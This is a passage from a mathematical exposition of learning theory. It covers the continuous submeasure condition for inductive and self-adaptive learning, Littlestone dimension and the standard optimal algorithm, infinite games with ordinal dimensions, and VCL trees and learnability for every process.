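In both settings, a rule is strongly universally consistent under a process if, for every target function, L(n) → 0 with probability one as n grows. For each n, the learner has to make predictions for an infinite future with only n labels.

The doubling sequence, which moves to a new point in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, is learnable online but in neither of these settings. After 1,000 labelled rounds, the learner has the labels of 10 points. The sequence leaves the tenth after round 1,023 and never returns to any of them, so by round one million, 99.9 per cent of rounds have been on points whose labels the learner never saw. Without labels, a frozen predictor that is wrong about a point stays wrong for the whole block of rounds at that point, and each block is longer than all earlier ones combined. If coin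 tosses set the labels, the predictor will, with probability one, get longer and longer runs of blocks entirely wrong, so its average loss keeps returning to nearly 1. This happens for any number n of initial labelled rounds.

### The continuous submeasure condition

The *upper frequency* of a set A is the upper limit of the share of time that the process spends in it:

μ̂(A) = lim sup (1/T) · #{ t ≤ T : Xₜ ∈ A } as T → ∞.

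A process satisfies the *continuous submeasure condition* (CS), which Hanneke calls Condition 1, if for all measurable sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … that have no point in common,

E[ μ̂(Aₖ) ] → 0 as k → ∞.

The doubling sequence violates CS. Let Aₖ contain the k-th point and all later ones. No point belongs to every Aₖ, but the sequence eventually enters each Aₖ and stays there, so μ̂(Aₖ) = 1 for every k.

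The name comes from measure theory. A measure, such as length or probability, assigns to a union of disjoint sets the sum of their sizes. A *submeasure* assigns at most that sum, assigns 0 to the empty set, and never assigns less to a set than to a part of it. The expected upper frequency is always a submeasure, but often not a measure. For instance, if a sequence alternates between two points in blocks, each three times as long as the last, then each point has upper frequency 3/4, while the two together have upper frequency 1. "Continuous" means that the size goes to zero as the sets shrink to nothing, which CS requires.

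A learner can fail once the labels stop, even if the process keeps returning to every point. Consider a sequence of whole numbers that visits each number infinitely often, each time for a block much longer than everything before it. Every number then has upper frequency 1, and so does the set of numbers from k onwards, for every k. A learner that stops receiving labels after n rounds has seen only finitely many numbers, and each of the others will at times account for nearly all rounds so far.

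Hanneke gives several equivalent forms of CS. Each of the following is equivalent to it:

- For every countable measurable partition, the upper frequency of all cells from the k-th onwards goes to zero with probability one as k grows.
- For every such partition, the upper frequency of all cells that the process has not visited by round n goes to zero with probability one as n grows.
- There is a countable list of measurable sets that approximates every measurable set, in the sense that the expected upper frequency of the points on which the two sets differ can be made as small as one likes.

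The first two forms are equivalent because the process eventually visits every cell that has positive upper frequency. So after enough rounds, the unvisited cells among the first k contribute nothing, and only cells after the k-th can contribute. Conversely, if k is large, the process takes a long time to reach any cell from the k-th onwards, so all of those cells are still unvisited at some late round.

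### The same processes in both settings

Hanneke proves that the learnable processes in both the inductive and self-adaptive settings are exactly those that satisfy CS. This holds for every bounded loss that the online theorem covers. A self-adaptive learner can ignore the later points, so it can learn every process that an inductive learner can. It remains to show that CS is necessary for self-adaptive learning and sufficient for inductive learning.

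The proof of necessity is the coin-toss argument for SMV with one change. If none of the first n points lies in a cell, the learner never finds out that cell's label, so it must guess on every visit, not just the first, and each guess is wrong with probability one half. Averaged over all labellings, the long-run loss is therefore at least half the upper frequency of the cells unvisited by round n. If the process violates CS, there is a partition for which this bound does not go to zero as n grows.

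Weak consistency leads to the same condition, unlike in online learning. The upper frequency of unvisited cells is measured over the whole future and can only fall as n grows. Failure therefore can't repeatedly disappear and return, as it does online in the process whose bad blocks become ever rarer.

CS completes a chain of conditions from independence to SMV. Each set of processes in the table contains the one before it.

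| Inclusion | Reason | A process only in the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. ⊂ stationary | Independent draws from one distribution have the same joint distribution at any starting time | One uniform draw, repeated forever |
| Stationary ⊂ CRF | Birkhoff's ergodic theorem | A stationary process with arbitrary points added at the start |
| CRF ⊂ CS | The expected long-run frequencies form a probability measure, and every probability measure is continuous | Two points in alternating blocks that triple in length |
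| CS ⊂ SMV | For large k, the process spends little time outside the first k cells, so it rarely finds new cells there | The doubling sequence |

CRF and CS differ whenever the space has at least two points, while CS and SMV differ exactly when the space is infinite. In a finite space, a decreasing sequence of sets with empty intersection is eventually empty, so every process satisfies both CS and SMV.

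### Why the learner should look at prefixes

Proving that CS is sufficient requires a rule that works when relative frequencies do not converge. Frozen nearest neighbour is universally consistent for i.i.d. points, but Hanneke constructs a CS process on which it fails. The process runs in stages on the interval from 0 to 1. In every k-th round of stage k, it takes the next point of an evenly spaced grid in one half of the interval, and in all other rounds it draws uniformly from the other half. The two halves swap roles after each stage. The target function labels all grid points 0 and everything else 1.

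When stage 4 ends in round 3,630, the right half contains 900 points from the latest grid but only 18 uniform draws, all from stage 3. Nearest neighbour therefore predicts 0 on at least 98 per cent of the right half. Stage 5 lasts about 66 million rounds, and four fifths of them are uniform draws from the right half, with label 1. A predictor frozen after round 3,630 gets nearly all of these draws wrong. In later stages the grid takes up a shrinking share of the rounds, so the average loss keeps returning to at least 98 per cent. The process satisfies CS because the upper frequency of any set is at most twice its length.

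The data contain the labels needed to avoid this failure. A function that gives 0 to the whole right half is wrong there in only 18 of the first 3,630 rounds, or 0.5 per cent. But all 18 errors fall in the first 30 rounds, so its average loss after round 30 was at least 60 per cent. Long-run performance depends on the level to which the average loss keeps returning, and a high average in the past is evidence of a high one in the future. Hanneke therefore scores each function by its highest average loss over many *prefixes* of the data, which are the first s rounds for a range of values of s up to n.

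The learner chooses from a fixed list of functions. For binary labels on the line, the list could contain every function that gives label 1 to finitely many intervals with rational endpoints, and 0 elsewhere. Under CS, the list contains functions arbitrarily close to any given target function. For example, if the target set is a countable union of such intervals, the part outside the first k intervals shrinks to the empty set as k grows, so CS implies that its expected upper frequency goes to zero. The same argument, applied to complements and further unions, covers all measurable sets.

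With n labelled points, the learner considers the first i functions on the list and picks the one with the lowest score. As n grows, i has to grow too, or the first i functions might never include a good approximation. But if i grows too fast, some function may do well on the first n rounds and badly later. A learner that knows the distribution of the process can calculate a safe i for each n, which proves that CS is sufficient for inductive learning. The safe i depends on the process, so this does not give a single rule for all processes.

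### A single self-adaptive rule

A self-adaptive learner can use the later points to check whether its i is safe. The check needs no labels, because it only compares functions on the list with one another. Hanneke's rule fixes in advance a minimum prefix length uᵢ, which grows without limit as i grows, and a tolerance γᵢ, which goes to zero. After m points, of which the first n have labels, it works as follows:

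1. For each pair among the first i functions, find the highest share of points on which the two disagree, over all prefixes of length uᵢ to n.
2. Find the same figure over all prefixes of length uᵢ to m.
3. Take the largest i, with uᵢ ≤ n, for which no pair's figure is more than γᵢ higher in step 2 than in step 1.
4. Among the first i functions, predict with the one that has the lowest score on the labelled prefixes of length uᵢ to n.

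Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and two functions disagree on at most 1 per cent of any labelled prefix. If they disagree on 30 per cent of the points by some later round, the labels gave little information about a region that now contains many of the points. The learner then moves to a smaller i.

Adding points never lowers the figure in step 2, so for fixed n the chosen i never increases. Since i is a positive whole number, it stops changing after finitely many rounds, and those rounds do not affect the long-run average. The final i grows without limit as n grows because, for any fixed number of functions, the first n rounds reveal nearly the highest disagreement that will ever occur once n is large enough.

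Let g be a good approximation among the first i functions, with average loss at most α on every prefix of length uᵢ or more. The chosen function scores at least as well as g on the labelled prefixes, so its average loss there is also at most α, and it disagrees with g on at most a 2α fraction of the points. By the check in step 3, the two disagree on at most a 2α + γᵢ fraction of any later prefix. Since g's own average loss is at most α, the chosen function's long-run loss is at most 3α + γᵢ, which goes to zero as n grows. The rule assumes only that the process satisfies CS, so it is optimistically universal.

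Hanneke also turned this rule into an online rule by taking a weighted vote among experts, where expert i uses only the first i labels. This online rule learns every CS process but, unlike Blanchard's capped rule, is not guaranteed to learn every SMV process.

### No single inductive rule

*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) calls self-adaptive learning a slight variation of inductive learning, but whether a universal rule exists depends on which of the two settings is used.

 

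As the same paper points out, an inductive learner has to commit to a predictor after a finite amount of data. In a countable space, the memorising rule is still optimistically universal, because it can err only on points it did not see in the first n rounds, and under CS the upper frequency of those points goes to zero as n grows. But Hanneke proves that no inductive rule is optimistically universal on any uncountable Polish space, including every Euclidean space.

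The proof takes an arbitrary inductive rule and builds a CS process on which it fails. A simplified version on the interval from 0 to 1 runs in phases. In phase k, every k-th round is a uniform draw with label 0, and all other rounds repeat the point 0, which has label 1. There are two cases:

- **Some phase k never ends.** This happens if, at every n in the phase, the rule has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ of predicting 1 on three quarters of the interval or more. With probability at least 2⁻ᵏ it then does so for infinitely many n. Uniform draws with label 0 make up 1/k of all rounds, so for each such n the long-run loss is at least 3/(4k).
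- **Every phase ends.** In each phase there is then a round n at which the rule, with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, predicts 0 on more than a quarter of the interval. From then until round n², every point is a uniform draw with label 1, and afterwards phase k + 1 begins. By round n², these draws make up almost all rounds so far. A predictor frozen at the end of any late phase gets more than a quarter of such draws wrong in all later phases, so its long-run loss is at least 1/4.

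A single target function must produce all the labels, even though uniform draws have label 0 in some rounds and label 1 in others. Hanneke does this by fixing some of the draws in advance. If phase k never ends, the point 0 and the earlier draws with label 1 form a fixed countable set, and all other numbers have label 0. If every phase ends, the draws with label 0 form a fixed countable set, and all other numbers have label 1. With probability one, the remaining random draws avoid the fixed set.

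At the end of a phase, an inductive learner has to guess whether uniform draws will remain rare or become common, while a self-adaptive learner can observe which happens. If uniform draws become common, functions that differ on much of the interval disagree more often, and the learner moves to a smaller i. It then considers shorter prefixes, which can include the end of an earlier phase, when uniform draws were also common and had label 1.

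In this simplified process, the share of time spent at the point 0 may never converge. The full proof adapts Nobel's construction for stationary ergodic pairs. It replaces that point with random draws from one half of the space and takes the draws with label 0 from the other half. The two halves consist of alternating stripes that become finer in each phase, so the relative frequencies converge. So no inductive rule is universally consistent even under all CRF processes, although the points in these counterexamples are independent and only their distributions change.

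## Which function classes can be learned on every sequence?

Littlestone's theory, unlike universal online learning, allows any sequence of points but requires the labels to fit a *concept class*, a set H of functions that the learner knows in advance. For some classes, one rule makes only finitely many mistakes on every such sequence. For all others, an opponent can force any rule to make a mistake in every round.

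The opponent replaces the process, choosing each point and then revealing its label after the learner predicts it. The labelled sequence must stay *realisable*, which means that after every round some function in H agrees with all the labels so far.

The opponent does not have to choose one function at the start, and there may be no function in H that agrees with the whole sequence of labels. Suppose each function in H gives label 1 to a single whole number and 0 to all others. As Hanneke and Wang point out, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … with every label 0 is realisable, although the function that is 0 everywhere does not belong to H. After any number of rounds, the functions for later numbers agree with all the labels so far.

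### Littlestone's theorem

If H is finite, the learner can list the functions that agree with all labels so far and predict the label that most of them give. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so this *halving algorithm* makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. The bound can be far too high. For 1,024 functions that each label a different single point 1 and all other points 0, the bound is ten mistakes, but the algorithm makes at most one.

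Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, found the exact number. A *Littlestone tree* of depth d is a complete binary tree with d levels of points. Two edges lead down from each point, one for label 0 and one for label 1. For every path from top to bottom, some function in H must give the points on the path the labels of the edges taken. The *Littlestone dimension* of H is the largest possible depth, or infinity if there is no largest. (According to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the name seems to come from a 2009 paper by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz.)

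For example, the eight threshold functions with thresholds 1 to 8 on the points 1 to 7 have dimension 3. A tree of depth 3 has 4 at the top, 2 and 6 below it, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 at the bottom. Each of its eight paths leads to a different threshold. The path with label 0 at 4, label 1 at 6 and label 0 at 5, for instance, leads to the threshold 6. The dimension is not higher than 3 because a tree of depth 4 would need 16 different functions.

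Littlestone proved that the dimension equals the best uniform mistake bound, which is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic rule can be guaranteed never to exceed.

No rule can guarantee fewer mistakes. The opponent can start with the point at the top of the tree, announce whichever label the learner did not predict, and follow that label's edge to the next point. In a tree of depth d, this causes d mistakes in a row, and some function in H agrees with all d labels. If the learner predicts at random, the opponent can choose the path by coin tosses, which still causes d/2 mistakes in expectation.

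The learner achieves the bound with the *standard optimal algorithm*. It keeps the same list as the halving algorithm, but compares dimensions instead of counting functions:

1. Split the functions that agree with all labels so far into those that give the current point label 0 and those that give it label 1.
2. Find the Littlestone dimension of each part, counting an empty part as −1.
3. Predict the label of the part with the larger dimension.

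If the list has dimension d, the two parts cannot both have dimension d, because placing a depth-d tree for each part below the current point would give a tree of depth d + 1. After a mistake, the part that remains has dimension no larger than the other's, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0 only one function remains, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

Littlestone gives an example where the two algorithms differ, with eight points, a₁ to a₈, and nine functions. Five of the functions each give label 1 to only one point, a different point from a₁ to a₅ for each function. The other four all give label 1 to a₆, and together they produce every combination of labels on a₇ and a₈. If the opponent starts with a₆, the halving algorithm predicts 0, because five of the nine functions do. If that is wrong, the remaining four functions allow two more mistakes, for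 a total of three. The standard optimal algorithm predicts 1, because the four functions that give a₆ label 1 have dimension 2 and the other five have dimension 1. It never makes more than two mistakes on this class.

Littlestone proved the theorem for finite classes, but the argument needs only a finite dimension. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) states it for infinite classes too. For example, suppose the points are vectors with d coordinates, and label 1 marks the vectors in an unknown subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The learner can predict 1 for every combination of vectors already known to have label 1, and 0 for the rest. A prediction of 1 is always right. Each wrong prediction of 0 adds a new direction to the known part of the subspace, so the learner makes at most d mistakes, although there are infinitely many subspaces. Bousquet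 and colleagues show that the dimension is also finite for a more general class that includes curved surfaces defined by polynomial equations.

Under a uniform bound of d mistakes, the mistakes can still come arbitrarily late. Littlestone notes that the opponent can repeat one point any number of times before moving on to points that cause mistakes. But the share of mistakes after T rounds is at most d/T, so it goes to zero on every realisable sequence.

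### Finitely many mistakes without a uniform bound

Every class of infinite dimension contains functions that behave like the thresholds above on arbitrarily large finite sets of points. Hatami and Lalov define a *threshold sequence* of length k as k points and k functions such that function i gives point j the label 1 exactly when i ≤ j. Repeated halving turns such a sequence into a tree, so a class that contains one has dimension at least log₂ k, rounded down. Conversely, by a result of Wilfrid Hodges, a class of finite dimension d ≥ 1 contains a threshold sequence of length at least log₂ d, rounded down. A class therefore has no uniform mistake bound exactly when it contains threshold sequences of every finite length.

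The learner may still make only finitely many mistakes on each sequence. We can divide the positive whole numbers into blocks, where block k contains the 2ᵏ numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Each function in the class has a threshold in one block. It labels the numbers from the threshold to the end of that block 1, and all other numbers 0.

The functions for block k form a threshold sequence of length 2ᵏ, so an opponent who stays in that block can force k mistakes. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the class has no uniform mistake bound. But a learner can predict 0 until it first sees a label of 1. It then knows the block, and at most 2ᵏ functions remain, so the halving algorithm makes at most k further mistakes. For example, if the first label of 1 occurs in block 20, the learner makes at most 21 mistakes, although the block contains more than a million numbers.

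This class has Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one. If the root of a tree is in block k, the branch under label 1 can have at most k more levels. Deeper trees need a different root, so they do not combine into a single infinite tree.

Bousquet and colleagues prove that this difference decides the matter for every class:

- If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, some rule makes only finitely many mistakes on every realisable sequence.
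- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, an opponent can force any learner to make a mistake in every round.

Their own example with blocks is similar, but allows every subset of a block to have label 1. This class has infinite VC dimension, yet for the same reason the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on each sequence.

They also give a geometric example in which the points have positive whole-number coordinates. A point has label 1 when a weighted sum of its coordinates, with unknown positive weights, reaches an unknown level. The learner predicts 1 exactly when a point is at least as large in every coordinate as some weighted average of points known to have label 1. A prediction of 1 is always right, so the learner makes mistakes only on points with label 1. Each of these points must be smaller in at least one coordinate than each earlier point with label 1. If there were infinitely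 many mistakes, Ramsey's theorem would give an infinite subsequence of them in which one coordinate kept decreasing, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

### Thresholds on the real line

Threshold functions on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree. Its top point is 1/2, the next level has 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. After any finite number of labels, an interval of thresholds remains possible, and the next point is the midpoint of that interval.

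The table shows five rounds against a learner that first predicts 0 and then always repeats the last label.

| Round | Point | Prediction | Label | Remaining thresholds between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Above 0, up to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.25, up to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | Above 0.25, up to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.3125, up to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 0 | 1 | Above 0.3125, up to 0.34375 |

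The intervals shrink towards 1/3, and the function with threshold 1/3 agrees with every label, so the opponent could have fixed this function and the whole sequence of points before the first round. The same is true for any deterministic rule, because the opponent can calculate the rule's predictions in advance, but the limiting function may lie just outside the class. For example, if the label is 0 at 1/2 and 1 at every later point, the points approach 1/2 from above. Any threshold that fits all the labels would have to be greater than 1/2 but no greater than any of the later points, and no such number exists. The sequence is still realisable, because every finite beginning agrees with some threshold.

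In the class with blocks, halving stops when no whole number remains between two neighbours, but on the real line it can continue forever. Limited precision would make it stop there too. For instance, if all thresholds were multiples of 2⁻²⁰ between 0 and 1, the halving algorithm would make at most 20 mistakes.

Hanneke and Wang show that, for any class with an infinite Littlestone tree and any learning rule, there is a process on which the rule's share of mistakes does not vanish. Their proof chooses a path down the tree by coin tosses, which makes any rule err in half of all rounds, in expectation.

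### The infinite game

Bousquet and colleagues use a game with no fixed length to rule out classes in between, where the best rule keeps making mistakes but makes them ever more rarely. In each round, the opponent names a point and the learner then names a label for it. The learner wins as soon as no function in H agrees with all the named labels, and the opponent wins if the game goes on forever.

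Each label the learner names in this game stands for the label the opponent announces after a wrong prediction in the original problem. Naming the label 1 for a point corresponds to predicting 0 for it. If the opponent always contradicts the prediction, the true label is the one the learner named.

Gale and Stewart proved in 1953 that one player has a winning strategy in every game of this type, where one side's victory always comes after finitely many rounds. A position is *won* if the learner can force a victory from it. If the starting position is not won, there is a point for which neither label leads to a won position, since otherwise the learner could answer every point with a label that does and so force a victory. The opponent names such a point, and the new position is again not won, whichever label the learner names. The opponent can do this in every round. The learner then never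 wins, because victory means reaching a position where no function remains, and such a position is won.

A winning strategy for the opponent specifies the next point after every possible series of labels. This strategy forms an infinite Littlestone tree, which the opponent can use to make every prediction wrong. If H has no such tree, the learner has a winning strategy.

The learner still has to handle opponents who sometimes let a prediction be right. It does so by advancing the game only after a mistake:

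1. For the current point, find the label that the winning strategy would name, and predict the other label.
2. If the prediction is right, leave the game where it is.
3. If the prediction is wrong, add the point and its true label to the game and go on to the next round of the game.

The rounds with mistakes thus form a game in which the learner follows its winning strategy. If the learner made infinitely many mistakes, it would win the game after finitely many of them, and no function in H would agree with the labels announced so far. This cannot happen because the opponent must keep the sequence realisable, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

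Requiring only a vanishing share of mistakes, rather than finitely many, therefore makes no additional classes learnable. If some rule's share of mistakes vanishes on every realisable sequence, H has no infinite Littlestone tree, so some rule makes only finitely many mistakes on each. A middle case appears if the learner knows the whole sequence of points in advance. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* shows that, for some classes, the best possible number of mistakes then grows like log T.

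### Dimensions beyond the finite numbers

Gale and Stewart's theorem guarantees that a winning strategy exists but does not describe it. Bousquet and colleagues describe one by letting the Littlestone dimension be an *ordinal*. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones, so 0, 1, 2, … are followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. There are infinitely many ordinals below ω, but every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω leads to a finite number, which limits how many steps can remain.

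A class has dimension ω if its trees can have any finite depth, but choosing the top point limits the depth. It has dimension ω + 1 if the depth becomes limited only after the first two levels are chosen. The learner again predicts the label that leaves the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the mistakes must stop.

| Class | Dimension | Most mistakes by a suitable learner |
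|---|---|---|
| Single points on the whole numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Thresholds within finite blocks | ω | k + 1, if the first label of 1 is in block k |
| Thresholds on all integers, positive and negative | ω + 1 | Finite, but limited only after two mistakes |
| Thresholds on the real line | None (infinite tree) | One in every round |

Suppose that on the integers, the learner's first mistake shows that the threshold is at most 100. Infinitely many thresholds are still possible. The learner predicts 1 for each number below 100, because a label of 1 would still leave infinitely many candidates. If its next mistake is at −1,000,000, the threshold must lie between −999,999 and 100. That leaves 1,000,100 candidates, and the halving algorithm makes at most 19 more mistakes.

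### If the opponent must fix the function first

With a uniform bound, it makes no difference whether the opponent has to choose a function in H before the first round. The opponent needs only d rounds to force d mistakes, and some function in H agrees with all d labels. Without a uniform bound, it can matter a great deal, as in Kalociński and Steifer's example of all functions on the whole numbers that have label 1 at only finitely many points. An opponent who may change functions can announce any labels, because every finite series of labels fits some function in the class. But if the function is fixed, the learner can ensure that it makes only finitely many mistakes, as for any countable class.

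*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) studies the case where the opponent must fix the function in advance and the mistake bound may depend on the function but not on the points. Such a bound exists exactly when H is a union of countably many classes H₁, H₂, … of finite Littlestone dimension. The learner runs the standard optimal algorithm for every Hₙ and counts the mistakes each would have made. In each round it follows the algorithm with the lowest sum of its index n and its mistake count. If the function lies in Hₖ, which has dimension dₖ, this sum never exceeds dₖ + k for the k-th algorithm. The learner therefore follows at most dₖ + k algorithms and makes at most dₖ + k mistakes with each, for a total of at most (dₖ + k)².

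Lu's condition neither implies nor follows from the absence of an infinite Littlestone tree. The functions with finitely many labels of 1 satisfy Lu's condition but have an infinite tree, with the number n at every node of level n. A class from Bousquet and colleagues has no infinite tree but fails Lu's condition. Its points are finite sets of real numbers, and each function corresponds to a real number y and gives label 1 to the sets that contain y. A learner can predict 0 until the first label of 1, after which only the members of that set are candidates for y, so it makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence. But the class is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Since the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, the class does not satisfy Lu's condition. The number of mistakes depends on the size of the first set containing y, and no bound that depends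 only on y can cover every case.

### Learning curves for independent points

The theorem about infinite Littlestone trees assumes no distribution, but the same paper by Bousquet and colleagues also has results for i.i.d. examples. These concern *learning curves*, which describe how the expected risk falls as the number n of labelled examples grows. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner's expected risk is at most Ce^(−cn), where C and c may depend on the distribution. If H has such a tree, no learner can guarantee a curve that falls faster than 1/n. A larger structure, the VCL tree, determines which classes force arbitrarily slow learning.

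The online rule alone does not guarantee an exponential curve. On i.i.d. examples it stops making mistakes with probability one, but nothing limits the probability that this takes very long. Bousquet and colleagues therefore divide the examples into batches of size t, with t chosen so that the rule's predictor has zero risk after t examples with probability above 3/4. The learner trains a separate predictor on each batch and takes a majority vote. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the predictors are imperfect, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of batches. The learner does not know a suitable t, but can estimate one from part of the data.

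Thresholds on the real line are easy to learn from i.i.d. points, with a learning curve of order 1/n, even though an opponent can force a mistake in every round. A learner can place its threshold midway between the largest point labeled 0 so far and the smallest labeled 1. It can then err in round t only if the new point falls between those two, which makes the new point either the largest with label 0 or the smallest with label 1 among all t points. Each of the t points is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a mistake in round t is at most 2/t. The expected number of mistakes over the first million rounds is therefore less than 29.

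## What does it help to know both the process and the function class?

Hanneke and Wang study the processes between two extremes, independent draws and an opponent who chooses each point during the game. For a class H of functions with binary labels, they call a process learnable if some rule, possibly built for that process alone, makes a vanishing share of mistakes with probability one on every labelling that fits H. The labels must come from a fixed function, which, as before, may lie just outside H.

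### Thresholds on a known sequence

A learner that repeats the last label was wrong in all five rounds on the points 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.34375, which close in on 1/3. A learner that knows these points in advance can work out that thresholds label them in only six ways, because the labels depend only on how many of the five points lie below the threshold. The table shows the halving algorithm applied to these six labellings.

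| Round | Point | Remaining labellings that give it 0 | Remaining labellings that give it 1 | Prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The learner makes one mistake instead of five. In general, thresholds can label n distinct points in n + 1 ways, so halving makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million points. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) uses the same method of sorting the points and then halving.

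Without this knowledge, every rule fails on some path of repeated halving. So although each sequence has a rule that learns all thresholds on it, no single rule does this on every sequence.

A process can choose halves at random and still be easy to predict. Suppose a coin toss decides which half the points move into each time, so that they converge to a uniformly random number. Any fixed threshold differs from that number with probability one, so from some round on all points lie on the same side of the threshold, and the learner can repeat the last label. The hard case is a single path whose limit is exactly the threshold, and a learner that knows the path can prepare for it.

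### VCL trees

Whether every process is learnable for H depends on the *VCL tree* (VC–Littlestone tree), a structure that Bousquet and colleagues introduced for i.i.d. data. It resembles a Littlestone tree, but its nodes hold more points at each deeper level.

The top node is a single point a, with one edge for label 0 and one for label 1. Each edge leads to a pair of points, say (b, c) below label 0 and (d, e) below label 1. Each pair has four edges leading down, for the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first two levels therefore have eight paths, and for each path, some function in H must give the points the labels on the path's edges. For example, the path "0, then 10" requires a function that labels a as 0, b as 1 and c as 0. The eight paths lead to eight triples of points, each with eight edges leading down. In general, a node at depth k, counting the top as depth 0, holds k + 1 points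 and has 2ᵏ⁺¹ edges leading down.

Each path thus passes through ever larger sets of points that functions in H can label in every possible way. If H has VC dimension d, no such set has more than d points, so the tree has at most d levels. For thresholds, the tree stops after the top point. The class of all functions on the whole numbers has an infinite VCL tree. One such tree has 1 at the top, the pair (2, 3) in both nodes below it, (4, 5, 6) in all eight nodes below those, and so on.

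An infinite VC dimension does not guarantee an infinite VCL tree. In the earlier class with finite blocks, any part of a single block may have label 1. If the tree's top point has label 1, no set below it can be larger than that point's block, so that part of the tree ends.

Bousquet and colleagues show that a class can have an infinite VCL tree even if there is no infinite set of points whose finite subsets the class can label in every way. This is possible because different branches of the tree may use different points.

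### When every process is learnable

Hanneke and Wang prove that every process is learnable for H if and only if H has no infinite VCL tree.

The learner again relies on an infinite game, but in round k the opponent names k points and the learner answers with k labels. The learner wins once no function in H agrees with all its answers. If H has no infinite VCL tree, the learner has a winning strategy. In the prediction problem, the learner searches the data for k points whose true labels all match the strategy's answers. When it finds such a group, it plays those points as round k of the game and starts looking for groups of k + 1 points.

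This can happen only finitely often, because otherwise the strategy would win and no function in H would fit the data. After the last time it happens, the strategy assigns each group of k points a pattern of labels that never occurs. Functions that avoid all these patterns cannot label any k points in every possible way, so the learner now effectively faces a class of VC dimension at most k − 1.

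It remains to learn a class of finite VC dimension d on a known process. The learner divides time into batches, with m rounds in batch m. Suppose for the moment that it knows all the points in the current batch. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible label of the current point, count the sets of later points in the batch that the remaining functions could still label in every way.
2. Predict the label with the higher count.
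3. After a mistake, discard the functions that disagree with the true label.

If a set of later points is counted for both labels of the current point, then before the label was known, the functions could label that set together with the current point in every way, so that larger set was counted too. The two counts therefore add up to at most the previous count. A wrong prediction leaves the smaller count, so each mistake at least halves the count. The count starts at no more than about mᵈ, so the learner makes at most roughly d · log₂ m mistakes in the batch.

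On a random process, the learner knows only the distribution of the later points given the points so far. It chooses its prediction so that a mistake halves the count with probability at least one half. This roughly doubles the expected number of mistakes per batch, which is still of order d · log m. After allowing for random fluctuations, Hanneke and Wang show that the total number of mistakes is, with probability one, at most of order

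T^(3/4) · √(log T).

Apart from the logarithm, this bound on the share of mistakes falls like T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

If H has an infinite VCL tree, some fixed sequence is unlearnable for H, even for a learner that knows the whole sequence. Hanneke and Wang construct it by numbering the tree's nodes level by level, from left to right, skipping levels where necessary so that node k holds 2ᵏ⁻¹ points. The sequence lists the points of node 1, then node 2, and so on. Coin tosses choose a path down the tree, and the points on the path get the labels of the edges taken.

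For example, if node 10 lies on the path, its 512 points outnumber the 511 points before them, and each of their labels is a fresh coin toss. By the end of the node, the expected share of mistakes is therefore at least a quarter of all rounds so far, whatever rule the learner uses. The path passes through a node on every level, so this happens infinitely often.

The points off the path also need labels, and these must not reveal the coin tosses in advance. Hanneke and Wang use a 2023 result that any infinite VCL tree for binary labels can be replaced by an *indifferent* one. In an indifferent tree, the functions belonging to nodes below a given node all agree on the points of every node numbered before it. So when the path reaches a node, the labels of all earlier points are settled, whichever way the path continues.

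An infinite Littlestone tree would not be enough for this argument, because each node holds only one point. The first 20 levels contain about a million points, but only 20 of them lie on the path, so coin tosses would force only about ten mistakes in a million rounds.

### One rule for all processes

If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, a single rule makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence that fits the class, and so learns every process. Such a class cannot have an infinite VCL tree, because listing the points of each VCL node one below another would produce an infinite Littlestone tree. If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, every process is learnable but no single rule learns them all. Thresholds on the real line are the standard example.

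Blanchard's capped nearest-neighbour rule learns the class of all measurable functions on every process where any rule can, even though this class is much larger than the class of thresholds. No rule can learn the class of all measurable functions on a sequence of distinct points that converges to 1/3, so a single rule for that class need not handle such a sequence. Enlarging a class gives the rule more functions to learn, but it may also reduce the set of processes on which the rule has to learn them.

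Hanneke and Wang show with one example that enlarging a class can both destroy and restore a single rule. Let H₁ contain the threshold functions on the positive numbers, with label 0 everywhere else. Let H₂ contain every measurable function that gives all positive numbers the same label.

| Class | Infinite Littlestone tree? | Infinite VCL tree? | Learnable processes | One rule for all of them? |
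|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the positive whole numbers | No | No | All | Yes |
| Thresholds on the real line | Yes | No | All | No |
| H₂ | Yes | Yes | Those that satisfy SMV if all positive numbers count as one point | Yes |
| H₁ and H₂ together | Yes | Yes | Not all, but every process on the positive numbers | No |
| All measurable functions on the real line | Yes | Yes | Those that satisfy SMV | Yes |

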